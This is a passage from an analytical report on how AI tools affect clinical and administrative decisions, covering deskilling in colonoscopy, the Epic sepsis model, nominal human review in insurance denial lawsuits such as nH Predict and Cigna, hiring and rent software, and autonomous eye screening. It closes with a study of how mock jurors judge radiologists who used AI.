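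Sánchez reports that in the interim results of MASAI, a mammography trial, radiologists using AI recalled about 22 of every 1,000 women for more tests, and about six of them had cancer. The other 16 had an anxious wait and did not have cancer, but a radiologist who saw something suspicious on the scan was right to call them back. If she had seen nothing herself and had acted only on the software's mark, she could not defend the recall by citing the trial, because its results came from radiologists who examined the scans and judged the marks.

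## Skill loss and unnoticed failure during long use

A radiologist can judge the marks that software puts on a mammogram only if she can still read the image without them. Using the software every day may weaken that ability. She may search the image less thoroughly because she expects a mark wherever something is wrong. Regular use of the software may therefore make human review less able to catch the software's errors.

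Experienced doctors may lose a skill, trainees who start with a tool may never acquire it, and both may learn to make the same mistakes as the tool. Most of the research is on experienced doctors.

### The Polish colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021. From then on, the examination date determined whether the software was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 examinations after the change, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had an average of almost 28 years' experience.

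Before they began using the software, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). After they began using it, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained statistically significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change, so any additional adenomas the doctors missed were probably small.

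Detection may have fallen for reasons other than skill loss. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and adenomas were more than twice as common in patients aged 60 or over. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by whether a patient was over or under 60, which may not have removed its whole effect. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, as it would if those rates had been high partly by chance.

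A secondary result makes the study's main finding harder to interpret. When the software was on, doctors found an adenoma in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the original 28.4%. The doctors may have lost more skill than the software could make up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the study's data fit both explanations.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They also conclude that trials favouring the software may have exaggerated its benefit if doctors in the comparison group had been using AI on other days, because those doctors may do worse without it than they used to. In Poland, the software seemed to add 2.9 points compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but nothing compared with the months before.

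A study of US veterans' hospitals is less open to this objection. According to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, researchers randomly chose 42 facilities to receive the software and compared them with 97 that did not, so doctors in the comparison group were not switching between working with and without it. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the software and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% elsewhere. Deskilling in the comparison group can't explain the gain, but the study does not show how doctors who had the software would manage without it.

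Critics mostly accepted the Polish figures and disputed the cause. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. In a reply to letters about the study, Budzyń and two co-authors said the study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should establish whether the effect is real.

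### Later results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), the closest thing to a replication, found no loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

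The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the figures were 31.9% and 36.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland.

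The designs also differ in a way that might explain the results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may disappear once the software is gone. That sounds more like a lapse of attention than a loss of skill. A doctor who is used to prompts may relax on a day without them, and concentrate again when she knows that no more are coming. This would be good news for a hospital that gives up its software. It would be less reassuring where software still in use misses a polyp without warning, because the doctor would have no reason to start concentrating.

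In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) studied a Japanese hospital that had installed the software in half of its endoscopy units. They compared 4,712 matched patients over three years and found that detection without AI did not decline. Over that time, though, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, raised a more worrying possibility, that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. In the same data, doctors found more invasive cancers without the software than with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers reported 31 cancers without AI and 16 with it, and argued that unmeasured differences between the patients were a likelier explanation. The cancers averaged about 2 cm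 across, a size at which software should make little difference. Henry and East had also pointed to growths with severe cell changes, but those counts differed little, at 79 and 72 in groups of equal size.

These studies make it plausible that AI affects unaided work, but they don't establish that it does lasting damage. Sánchez calls the Polish result a signal, his term for a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding.

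### Skills that never develop, and errors that people learn

Trainees who have always worked with software have no earlier performance to compare against, so a before-and-after comparison won't reveal a skill they never learned. In their letter about the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps.

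The little evidence that exists is more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, but the study included only six endoscopists and relied on existing records. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors did not get worse either, but by the last phase they were nearly two years into the study and might have been expected to improve. That study also had no group of trainees who had never used the software, and some of the doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. A better study would randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI and then test everyone without it.

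People may also adopt a tool's errors. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, cite experiments in which users reproduced the biases of AI recommendations in their own later judgements. In a 2023 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Lucía Vicente and Helena Matute described volunteers who classified tissue images for an invented disease with help from an AI that made a consistent mistake. The volunteers kept making the same mistake when they no longer had the AI's help.

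The task was short and the participants had no medical training, so the result is far from showing that doctors pick up a tool's errors over years of practice. If they do, a hospital could not rely on a second doctor to catch those errors, because that doctor might have learned them from the same tool.

### The Epic sepsis model

The sepsis model that missed two-thirds of cases came from Epic, whose electronic records many US hospitals use. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63.

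The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.0. Epic's model scored 0.63, which means it ranked the two patients correctly in 63 of 100 such pairs. Epic's own documents had reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83.

The number of alerts a hospital can expect depends on the score at which the model raises one, so it can't be worked out from the AUC. At the threshold Wong and colleagues used, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays, and about seven in eight of those alerts were false. It flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics in time, so for most of the others the alert came too late to be much use or matched what doctors already suspected. Epic objected that hospitals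 have to tune the model before they use it. Moving the threshold would change the number of alerts but not the AUC.

Doctors could see the model's false alarms but not the cases it missed. When it gave a low score to a patient with sepsis, a doctor usually made the diagnosis herself, and nothing on her screen drew attention to the missing alert.

The health news site STAT reported in October 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model and now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model depend less on whether doctors had ordered antibiotics. The 0.63 therefore applies to an earlier version at one health system. A hospital that uses the newer version has to test it on its own patients, since the overhaul is not evidence that the model works there.

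### Physicians who saw the outcomes

Doctors may keep trusting a faulty AI tool even when they see how each patient responds to treatment. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians. An AI system labelled fictitious patients with a fictional rare disease as either highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. The physicians treated a series of these patients and learned how each one did. The labels were wrong, because all patients were equally sensitive, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes and kept trusting the system.

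This can happen when a treatment works only some of the time. Suppose it helps 12 of 20 patients in each group. A physician who believes the labels can take the 12 recoveries in the "sensitive" group as confirmation and the eight failures as bad luck. In the other group, she can take the eight failures as confirmation and the 12 recoveries as exceptions. She will discover the error only if she compares the two recovery rates.

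She would learn less from real patients, because they differ in many ways besides the label and their results may arrive weeks later or go to another doctor. She may also decide not to treat the "insensitive" patients, and then she would never see the recoveries that would have proved the label wrong.

### How a tool affects the data used to check it

A hospital that looks for errors in its own records faces the same problem on a larger scale, because the tool has influenced what the records contain. Suppose that software flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would deteriorate without extra care. The nurses give all of them extra care, and 30 of the 40 stay well. The records now show that only ten of the 100 flagged patients deteriorated, and an auditor may conclude that 90% of the warnings were false. If the developer retrains the model on these records, it will learn that such patients are at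 low risk. It will then stop flagging them, and they will lose the care that kept them well. Lenert, Matheny and Walsh described this problem in a 2019 paper with the apt title *Prognostic Models Will Be Victims of Their Own Success, Unless…*

A diagnostic tool's influence on doctors can hide its errors, so the tool will appear more accurate the more doctors defer to it. If the tool classifies a malignant tumour as benign and the doctor therefore orders no biopsy, the hospital has no record of the cancer, at least for a while, and the tool's answer counts as correct. If a doctor adopts the tool's wrong diagnosis, an auditor who compares the tool's output with the patient's notes will find that they agree.

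A model's predictions can also depend on doctors' own decisions. An order for antibiotics often means that a doctor already suspects sepsis, so a model that uses such orders can score well by reflecting that suspicion. Fahad Kamran and colleagues examined this for the Epic model in a 2024 paper in *NEJM AI*. The AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful, it was 0.53, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance.

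To avoid these problems, a hospital needs some judgements that the tool has not influenced. It can have a second doctor assess a random sample of cases without seeing the output, or run a new version silently before showing its predictions to staff. Hiding the warnings of a tool already in use would give cleaner data, but is hard to justify to the patients concerned if the warnings help them.

### Unaided performance, overrides and their outcomes

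**Unaided performance** shows whether people are keeping the skills they need to check the tool. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off. Di Santi and Florida propose measuring the change in unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. For a doctor whose accuracy falls from 85% to 81% in two years, this rate is minus two percentage points a year. Di Santi and Florida argue that organisations should improve the joint performance of people and AI only to the extent that this rate does not fall below zero, but they have tested their measures only in a computer simulation.

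A hospital would need roughly 800 unaided colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one. Few endoscopists do that many in a year, so the hospital could monitor a department this way but not each doctor.

Those examinations also put patients at risk. If software helps doctors find adenomas in eight more patients per 100, and advanced growths in about one more, 800 examinations without it would leave about 64 additional patients with an undetected adenoma, including about ten with an advanced one. A test on recorded examinations puts no patient at risk, though doctors may concentrate harder when they know it is a test. The problem is easier to solve in mammography, because a radiologist can record her own reading before the software shows its marks, and the patient still benefits from both.

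Override rates are useful only if the hospital knows which recommendations were right, and a good tool makes so few errors that it is hard to measure how often staff catch them. If a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, an audit of 200 cases will contain about ten errors. If staff caught five of them, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. A hospital therefore has to collect errors over a long period or plant some. Airport security software plants them by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and recording whether the screener notices. A radiology department could mix old scans with deliberately wrong marks into the day's work, as long as it revealed the test before anyone acted on the result.

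**Outcomes after overrides** must be compared with outcomes in similar cases where staff followed the tool, for the same reason as in the hiring study by Hoffman and his colleagues. Treatment can also hide whether an override was right. If a doctor ignores a low sepsis score, gives antibiotics and the patient recovers, she may have saved the patient's life or treated someone who never had sepsis. The reviewer needs test results that can distinguish these two cases, ideally from samples taken before the antibiotics.

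### Which skills can lapse

Losing a skill does not always harm patients. Van de Sande and colleagues distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to something else. An endoscopist with good software might spend less effort on spotting each polyp and more on exposing the whole lining of the bowel. They compare skill reallocation to the effects of calculators and autopilots, and consider it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities people need when the automation is absent, degraded or misleading.

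If the only concern is that the software will sometimes be unavailable, patients can still gain on average even when doctors lose skill. Suppose that software raises detection by eight percentage points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers detection by six points when it is off, which attributes the whole Polish decline to deskilling. Patients then gain on average if the software runs for more than 43% of examinations. If it runs for 98% of them, the average gain is 7.7 points. This assumes that doctors' detection rate with the software is eight points higher than it was before they had it, which was not the case in Poland.

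A misleading tool is a bigger problem than an unavailable one. If the software breaks down, the doctor knows and can postpone the examination or ask a colleague to do it, but if it is running and misses a growth, the patient depends on the doctor's own ability to find it. A hospital can therefore let a skill lapse more safely if nobody needs that skill to catch the tool's mistakes. For example, a pharmacist who can no longer do long division is not a danger if she still notices when a dose is ten times too high.

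By that standard, endoscopists should keep the ability to find polyps. In the US veterans' study, the software did not improve the detection of sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also turn into cancer, so patients still depend on the doctor to find them. These lesions would also be a good test of skill reallocation, because endoscopists who use the attention they save to inspect the bowel more thoroughly should find more of them.

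## Cases in which the recommendation became the decision

A reviewer may be skilled enough to catch a tool's mistakes, but if her employer gives her no opportunity to act on them, the tool's recommendation becomes the decision, regardless of who signs it.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that the recommendation became the decision. Suppose a tool is right in 97 of 100 cases. A careful reviewer who accepts all 97 and catches two of the three mistakes approves 98% of the recommendations. A colleague who reads nothing and rejects two cases at random also approves 98%. An investigator has to look at how the two reviewers work to tell them apart.

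### Four signs in the records

Four signs suggest that people no longer decide:

- **Targets tied to the output.** The employer judges staff by how closely their decisions match the tool's. Bonus schemes and performance reviews would show this.
- **Too little time per case.** Staff approve cases faster than anyone could read them. Computer logs usually record the times.
- **Penalties for departing from the tool.** These range from dismissal to extra paperwork. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, having to type in a corrected figure was enough to make people reject fewer of the AI's figures.
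- **Automatic action before review.** The system sends the rejection or stops the payment, and a person looks at the case only if someone complains.

Each sign can have an innocent explanation. A pharmacist needs only seconds to see that a dose is ten times too high. An employer may also have good reason to discourage overrides, since the managers who most often overrode a hiring test hired workers who left sooner. A penalty for overriding becomes a problem when it applies even when the override was right, because staff then have a reason to follow advice they know is wrong.

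Much of the evidence comes from lawsuits, where it matters who is making a claim. When a US judge decides whether to dismiss a case at the start, she assumes that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true, so a ruling that lets the case continue doesn't show that they are true.

### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

Medicare Advantage plans are private plans that provide the benefits of Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. They cover post-acute care, such as rehabilitation in a nursing facility after a hospital stay. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, UnitedHealthcare covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for almost a year of care until he died.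 His estate and other members sued UnitedHealth Group, the insurer's parent company, in November 2023.

nH Predict, a tool from the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of about six million earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will need to stay. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used these estimates in place of doctors' judgement to decide when to stop paying.

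They allege two of the four signs directly. They say the company set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected, and that it disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the projections, even if the patient needed more care. They cite reporting by STAT for both claims. No court has yet ruled on whether either claim is true.

If the target existed, it would have left very little room for judgement. If the tool projected 17 days for each of 100 patients and the 1% applied to the total of 1,700 days, staff could approve 17 extra days. One patient with a slow-healing fracture could use all of them, and staff could then extend another stay only by sending someone else home earlier than projected. If the limit applied to each patient separately, it would allow each about four extra hours.

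UnitedHealth denies that the tool decides coverage. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals, can approve care but can't deny it. The company says that a coordinator who is unsure whether a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who makes an individual decision under Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. It also says that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorisation, the approval of care before it starts, since May 2023.

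The company says that coordinators use nH Predict to help plan discharges and decide when to review whether a patient still needs to be in the facility. The coordinators remain responsible for the schedule, but the review date can influence the decision about coverage even if nobody consults the tool when making that decision. If the projection is 17 days and the coordinator schedules her review for day 16, the question of ending coverage comes up then rather than on day 25. A physician who has never seen the projection could still make an independent decision, but at a time the tool had suggested.

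A length-of-stay target, if there was one, would also have pressured the coordinators before any case reached a physician, so both accounts could be partly true. To find out, a court would need to know how often coordinators moved the review date away from the projection, what happened to those who did, and how long physicians spent on each case.

### What the "90% error rate" measures

The plaintiffs say nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure that has spread widely on social media. They base it on their claim that more than 90% of denials are reversed on appeal. That reversal rate would be the tool's error rate only if the tool had made every denial and the appealed denials were typical of the rest.

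They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, but the study they cite for this covers Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which are a different kind of insurance.

Better figures come from a June 2026 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, which covers requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in June 2024. According to Becker's summary, *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, insurers denied 12% of requests, patients or their providers appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials.

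Out of 1,000 requests, that makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 21 reversals, so insurers reversed at least 17% of the denials. Nobody knows how many of the 98 or so unappealed denials were wrong, because a patient's decision not to appeal doesn't show that the denial was correct. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and some may have won by sending in records that the first reviewer lacked, so the 95% reversal rate on appeal probably overstates the share of all denials that were wrong.

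Patrick Connole reports that AHIP, the insurers' trade association, called the report flawed and complained that the inspector general ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care. That variation may explain why insurers check requests so closely, but not why they reverse almost every denial that someone challenges.

The report is evidence of a bad process, but it can't show that nH Predict was the cause. UnitedHealth says it had stopped using the tool for prior authorisation more than a year before June 2024.

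### How a promise in the plan documents kept the case alive

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven claims (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Federal Medicare law already governs how insurers decide coverage, so the plaintiffs couldn't use state law to argue that the denials were unreasonable.

Two claims survived, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith. UnitedHealthcare had told members in its plan documents that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make decisions about their care. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on what Medicare should have covered.

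The lawsuit therefore concerns who made the decisions, and only indirectly whether the decisions were good. If the company had told its members that software would decide, these claims would have had little basis.

Tunheim also excused the plaintiffs from completing Medicare's appeals process, which they would normally have to do before suing. They allege that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that came near the end of the process so that none reached a court. He accepted these allegations as true for the purpose of the ruling. If they are true, patients could contest a single denial but had almost no way to challenge the practice behind it.

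In the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March, a magistrate judge decided which internal records the company had to hand over. They include:

- policies and training materials on post-acute claims in nursing facilities, going back to January 2017
- documents on whether nH Predict was designed to take the place of physicians' decisions
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on post-acute care
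- records of the company's internal AI Review Board and the names of its members
- projected savings on post-acute care from the purchase of naviHealth.

The judge refused to order the release of the source code and the data, rules and medical guidelines behind the tool. The plaintiffs did get pay and disciplinary records, which are probably more useful for finding out whether the tool replaced coordinators' judgment. The code might show how nH Predict calculates 17 days, but the records can show what happened to a coordinator who thought a patient needed 25. The judge said the parties could argue later about whether the company uses the tool to make coverage decisions.

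She also cited a US Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. But naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects.

The case has not reached trial. The plaintiffs now argue that members overpaid for insurance because they paid for review by professionals and did not get it. In August 2026, the company asked to add the defence that courts may not award damages that would in effect change a price regulators had approved. The plaintiffs opposed this in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), which gives 31 December 2026 as the date for class certification, the step at which a judge decides whether they can sue on behalf of all affected members. HEALTH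 CARE un-covered describes the filings since then as mostly routine. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that physicians, not AI, decide medical necessity (*Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*).

### Cigna's batch denials

At the US insurer Cigna, the most telling sign that the recommendation became the decision is how little time doctors spent on each claim. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's PxDx system compared the diagnosis on a claim with the test or treatment and flagged combinations that the company did not consider valid. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches. In two months of 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

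At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours. At two minutes each, the doctors would have needed 10,000 hours. No one can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so if that figure is right, the doctors did not review individual cases.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting technology and not AI, that it covers common, low-cost procedures, and that it speeds up payment to doctors. The company also pointed out that PxDx is used after patients have been treated, so it doesn't deny anyone care. These are reasonable points about the software. Computers are good at matching two codes, and a patient who gets an unexpected bill is better off than one who has to leave a nursing home.

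But they don't explain why a doctor signed. Cigna could have refused payment in its own name if the mismatch alone justified it, and if the decision needed medical judgement, nobody had supplied any. The signature made the refusal look like a medical opinion and meant the doctor could be blamed for it.

Presenting Cigna's denials as physicians' decisions may have discouraged patients from objecting. A patient told that a physician found her test unnecessary has less reason to suspect a wrong code than one told that a computer found a mismatch. According to ProPublica, Cigna expected only about 5% of people to appeal one group of denials.

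Cigna's members have also sued the company, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case continue. As in the UnitedHealth case, the members rely on plan terms that left decisions about medical necessity to a medical director.

### Workday and applicants who never reach a recruiter

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was turned down every time. He sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

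One rejection reached him at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he had applied. Few recruiters work at that hour, so the software appears to have rejected him before anyone reviewed his application. The timing doesn't show what the software based the rejection on. The employer might have told the system to reject everyone without a particular licence, in which case the employer made the decision in advance and the software only carried it out.

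Judge Rita Lin relied on a similar distinction in July 2024, when she ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who use its software, because it may have taken over work they had traditionally given to their staff. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools recommended some applicants and rejected others, rather than only applying employers' own criteria. Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency.

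Workday replies that it makes no hiring decisions and that its customers control their own hiring. That may be true of the contracts, but who controls hiring in practice depends on what recruiters do with the applicants the software ranks low. If a recruiter opens only the top 30 of 300 applications, the software has in effect rejected the other 270, although nobody gave it the authority to do so.

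In May 2025, Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which allows other applicants aged 40 or over to join. Workday had objected that its customers use the tools in different ways, but Lin thought the applicants had enough in common because Workday's AI had allegedly scored or screened all of them. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate.

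The size of the vendor matters even if no single employer does anything unusual. Suppose ten employers each have a 60% chance of wrongly turning down a suitable applicant. The chance that all ten reject her is about 0.6% if they judge independently, but 60% if they all follow the same score. In the second case, applying to the other nine would not help an applicant whom the first had wrongly rejected, although each employer could truthfully say that she was free to apply elsewhere.

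### Landlords who followed the same rent recommendations

RealPage, a US software company, recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued it under competition law. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and leases, that the software used this data to recommend prices to all of them, and that this raised rents. They also alleged that RealPage pressured landlords to comply, including through a setting that accepted recommendations automatically and advisers who questioned landlords when they departed from the recommendations. RealPage has maintained that landlords are free to reject its recommendations.

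The harm in this case would not depend on whether landlords still used their own judgment. In an invented example, a landlord has 100 flats let at $1,000 a month. If she alone raises the rent by 5%, eight tenants leave for cheaper buildings nearby, and her monthly income falls from $100,000 to $96,600. If every landlord in the area raises rents by 5%, tenants have nowhere cheaper nearby to go, so only two leave and her income rises to $102,900.

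A landlord could study the recommended rent for an hour and correctly conclude that it was good advice, but her tenants would still pay more because her competitors had received the same advice. In medicine, an attentive reviewer protects the patient. Here, the reviewer gains from the recommendation, and the tenants it harms have no part in the decision.

The settlement with RealPage that the Justice Department proposed in November 2025 mostly changes what the software may do, instead of asking landlords to check it more carefully. RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a recommended rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate local effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competing landlords' prices, and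 accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the government under the agreement, so the allegations remain unproven.

### Eye screening with no doctor at the point of care

The companies in these lawsuits all say that people make the decisions, but the makers of some medical systems say openly that the software does. US regulators authorised the first such system in 2018. It was the retinopathy system that Sánchez describes, now called LumineticsCore and made by Digital Diagnostics. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes, and the software reports that the patient should either see a specialist or return for another test in 12 months.

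If 100 of every 1,000 patients have the disease, and the system is as accurate as it was in its trial of 900 people, it will find about 87 of the 100 cases, miss 13 and send about 84 healthy people to a specialist. The specialist can correct the false alarms, but the 13 missed patients have to wait for their next test, and some may lose sight in the meantime.

The software should be compared with what would happen without it, and many people with diabetes don't have their eyes checked. Risa Wolf and colleagues tested the software in a 2024 trial with 164 young patients. All of those offered the automated test during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye doctor completed an exam. If specialists never made a mistake but only 22% of patients saw one, they would find about 22 of the 100 cases, and the software would find 87. This assumes that adults behave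 like the young people in the trial, and that patients get treatment after the software finds the disease.

Full automation also makes the evidence easier to interpret, because the results don't depend on how doctors respond to advice. The retinopathy trial tested the system diagnosing patients by itself, which is how clinics now use it. A clinic still has to check that its camera, staff and patients resemble those in the trial.

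The company has also accepted responsibility that makers of advisory tools usually don't. In a 2020 paper, its founder Michael Abràmoff and two colleagues argued that the creator of an autonomous system should be liable for harm caused by its diagnoses, as long as the clinic uses the system properly and for its approved purpose. The company carries malpractice insurance for this. Abràmoff has a commercial interest in the argument, since clinics are more likely to buy a product that doesn't expose them to lawsuits. But unlike a statement that "the doctor decides," accepting liability costs the company money if the system performs badly.

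The commitment's value to the 13 patients is less clear. Because the company had announced the error rate in advance, it could describe their missed diagnoses as expected. Agreeing to be the party that patients sue is different from agreeing to compensate everyone the system misdiagnoses. A patient who relied on a negative result would want to know which the company had promised.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

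In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common medicines for long-term conditions and excludes controlled substances such as opioids. The patient answers questions about her health, and the system either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers her to a doctor. The state temporarily waived some of its rules to allow the pilot.

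Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system acts alone. These reviews are a real check, but even if they found no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 12 in 1,000. An error that harms one patient in 1,000 would probably not appear in the reviews at all, so the state also needs to follow patients after the reviews end.

Doctronic has said that its system's treatment plan matched that of physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases. That figure doesn't measure whether the plans were right, and urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions. The main danger in a renewal is that something has changed since the last prescription, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine from another doctor. The system can ask about these, but it can't notice that a patient has lost weight or seems confused.

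The company obtained malpractice insurance for the system, so a patient who is harmed can seek compensation. The patient also knows that no doctor looked at her request, whereas a Cigna member whose denial carried a doctor's name did not know this about her own case.

### Declared automation compared with nominal review

Telling people that software decided their case has a clear advantage over claiming a human review that happened in name only, because they can then ask for a person to judge it. If they believe a person has already considered their case, asking seems pointless.

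Openly automating a decision also puts responsibility on a party that can correct errors. Digital Diagnostics can improve its software, whereas a doctor who has 1.2 seconds per claim has no time to correct anything. A company that can't point to a human reviewer also has to show that its software is good enough without one.

A defender of nominal review could answer that even a hurried reviewer sometimes notices something absurd, such as a bill for a pregnancy test on a man of 80. An organisation can also turn weak review into real review by giving reviewers more time, which is easier than rehiring reviewers it has dismissed. These are good reasons to repair the review, but they don't justify calling it real review before it is repaired.

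Being open about an unsuitable use of AI doesn't make it acceptable. Suppose UnitedHealthcare announced that software would decide when to stop paying for nursing care, and named an executive responsible for it. Members could no longer complain of a broken promise, and some would choose another insurer. But the software would still have less information about a patient's recovery than the therapist who sees her every day. The insurer would also still save money whenever it stopped paying too early, and a patient with a broken leg can't easily wait for compensation.

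The retinopathy system is easier to defend because it answers a narrow question that specialists can check, and the patient and the clinic both want the right answer. The Utah pilot meets the second condition but only partly the first, because whether a medicine is still suitable can depend on facts nobody thought to ask about.

By the same reasoning, an insurer could let software approve claims automatically and have a person with enough time decide every denial. This resembles the division that UnitedHealth says it makes between its coordinators and its physicians. Wrong approvals would cost the insurer some money, but no patient would lose care because of a projection. This works for insurance because the patient wants the claim approved and approval rarely harms her. It would not work for prescriptions, where approving the wrong renewal can injure the patient.

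## How jurors, patients and colleagues judge advised decisions

A professional who makes a decision with advice from AI may have to defend it to people who were not involved. If a patient sues, jurors may decide whether the doctor was careless. Other patients decide whether to trust her, and colleagues form an opinion of her skill. In studies, which mostly use vignettes, jurors tend to blame a doctor more if she rejected correct advice from AI, but patients and colleagues tend to think less of a doctor who uses AI at all.

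### A brain bleed that the software flagged

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary malpractice case. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the patient or the family was suing. Each participant answered a single yes-or-no question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care (2 Minute Medicine, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*). A "no" counted as siding with the patient. The experiment appeared in NEJM AI in 2025, and the results below come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

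| What jurors read about the AI | Sided with the patient (brain bleed) | Sided with the patient (lung cancer) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed the abnormality too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
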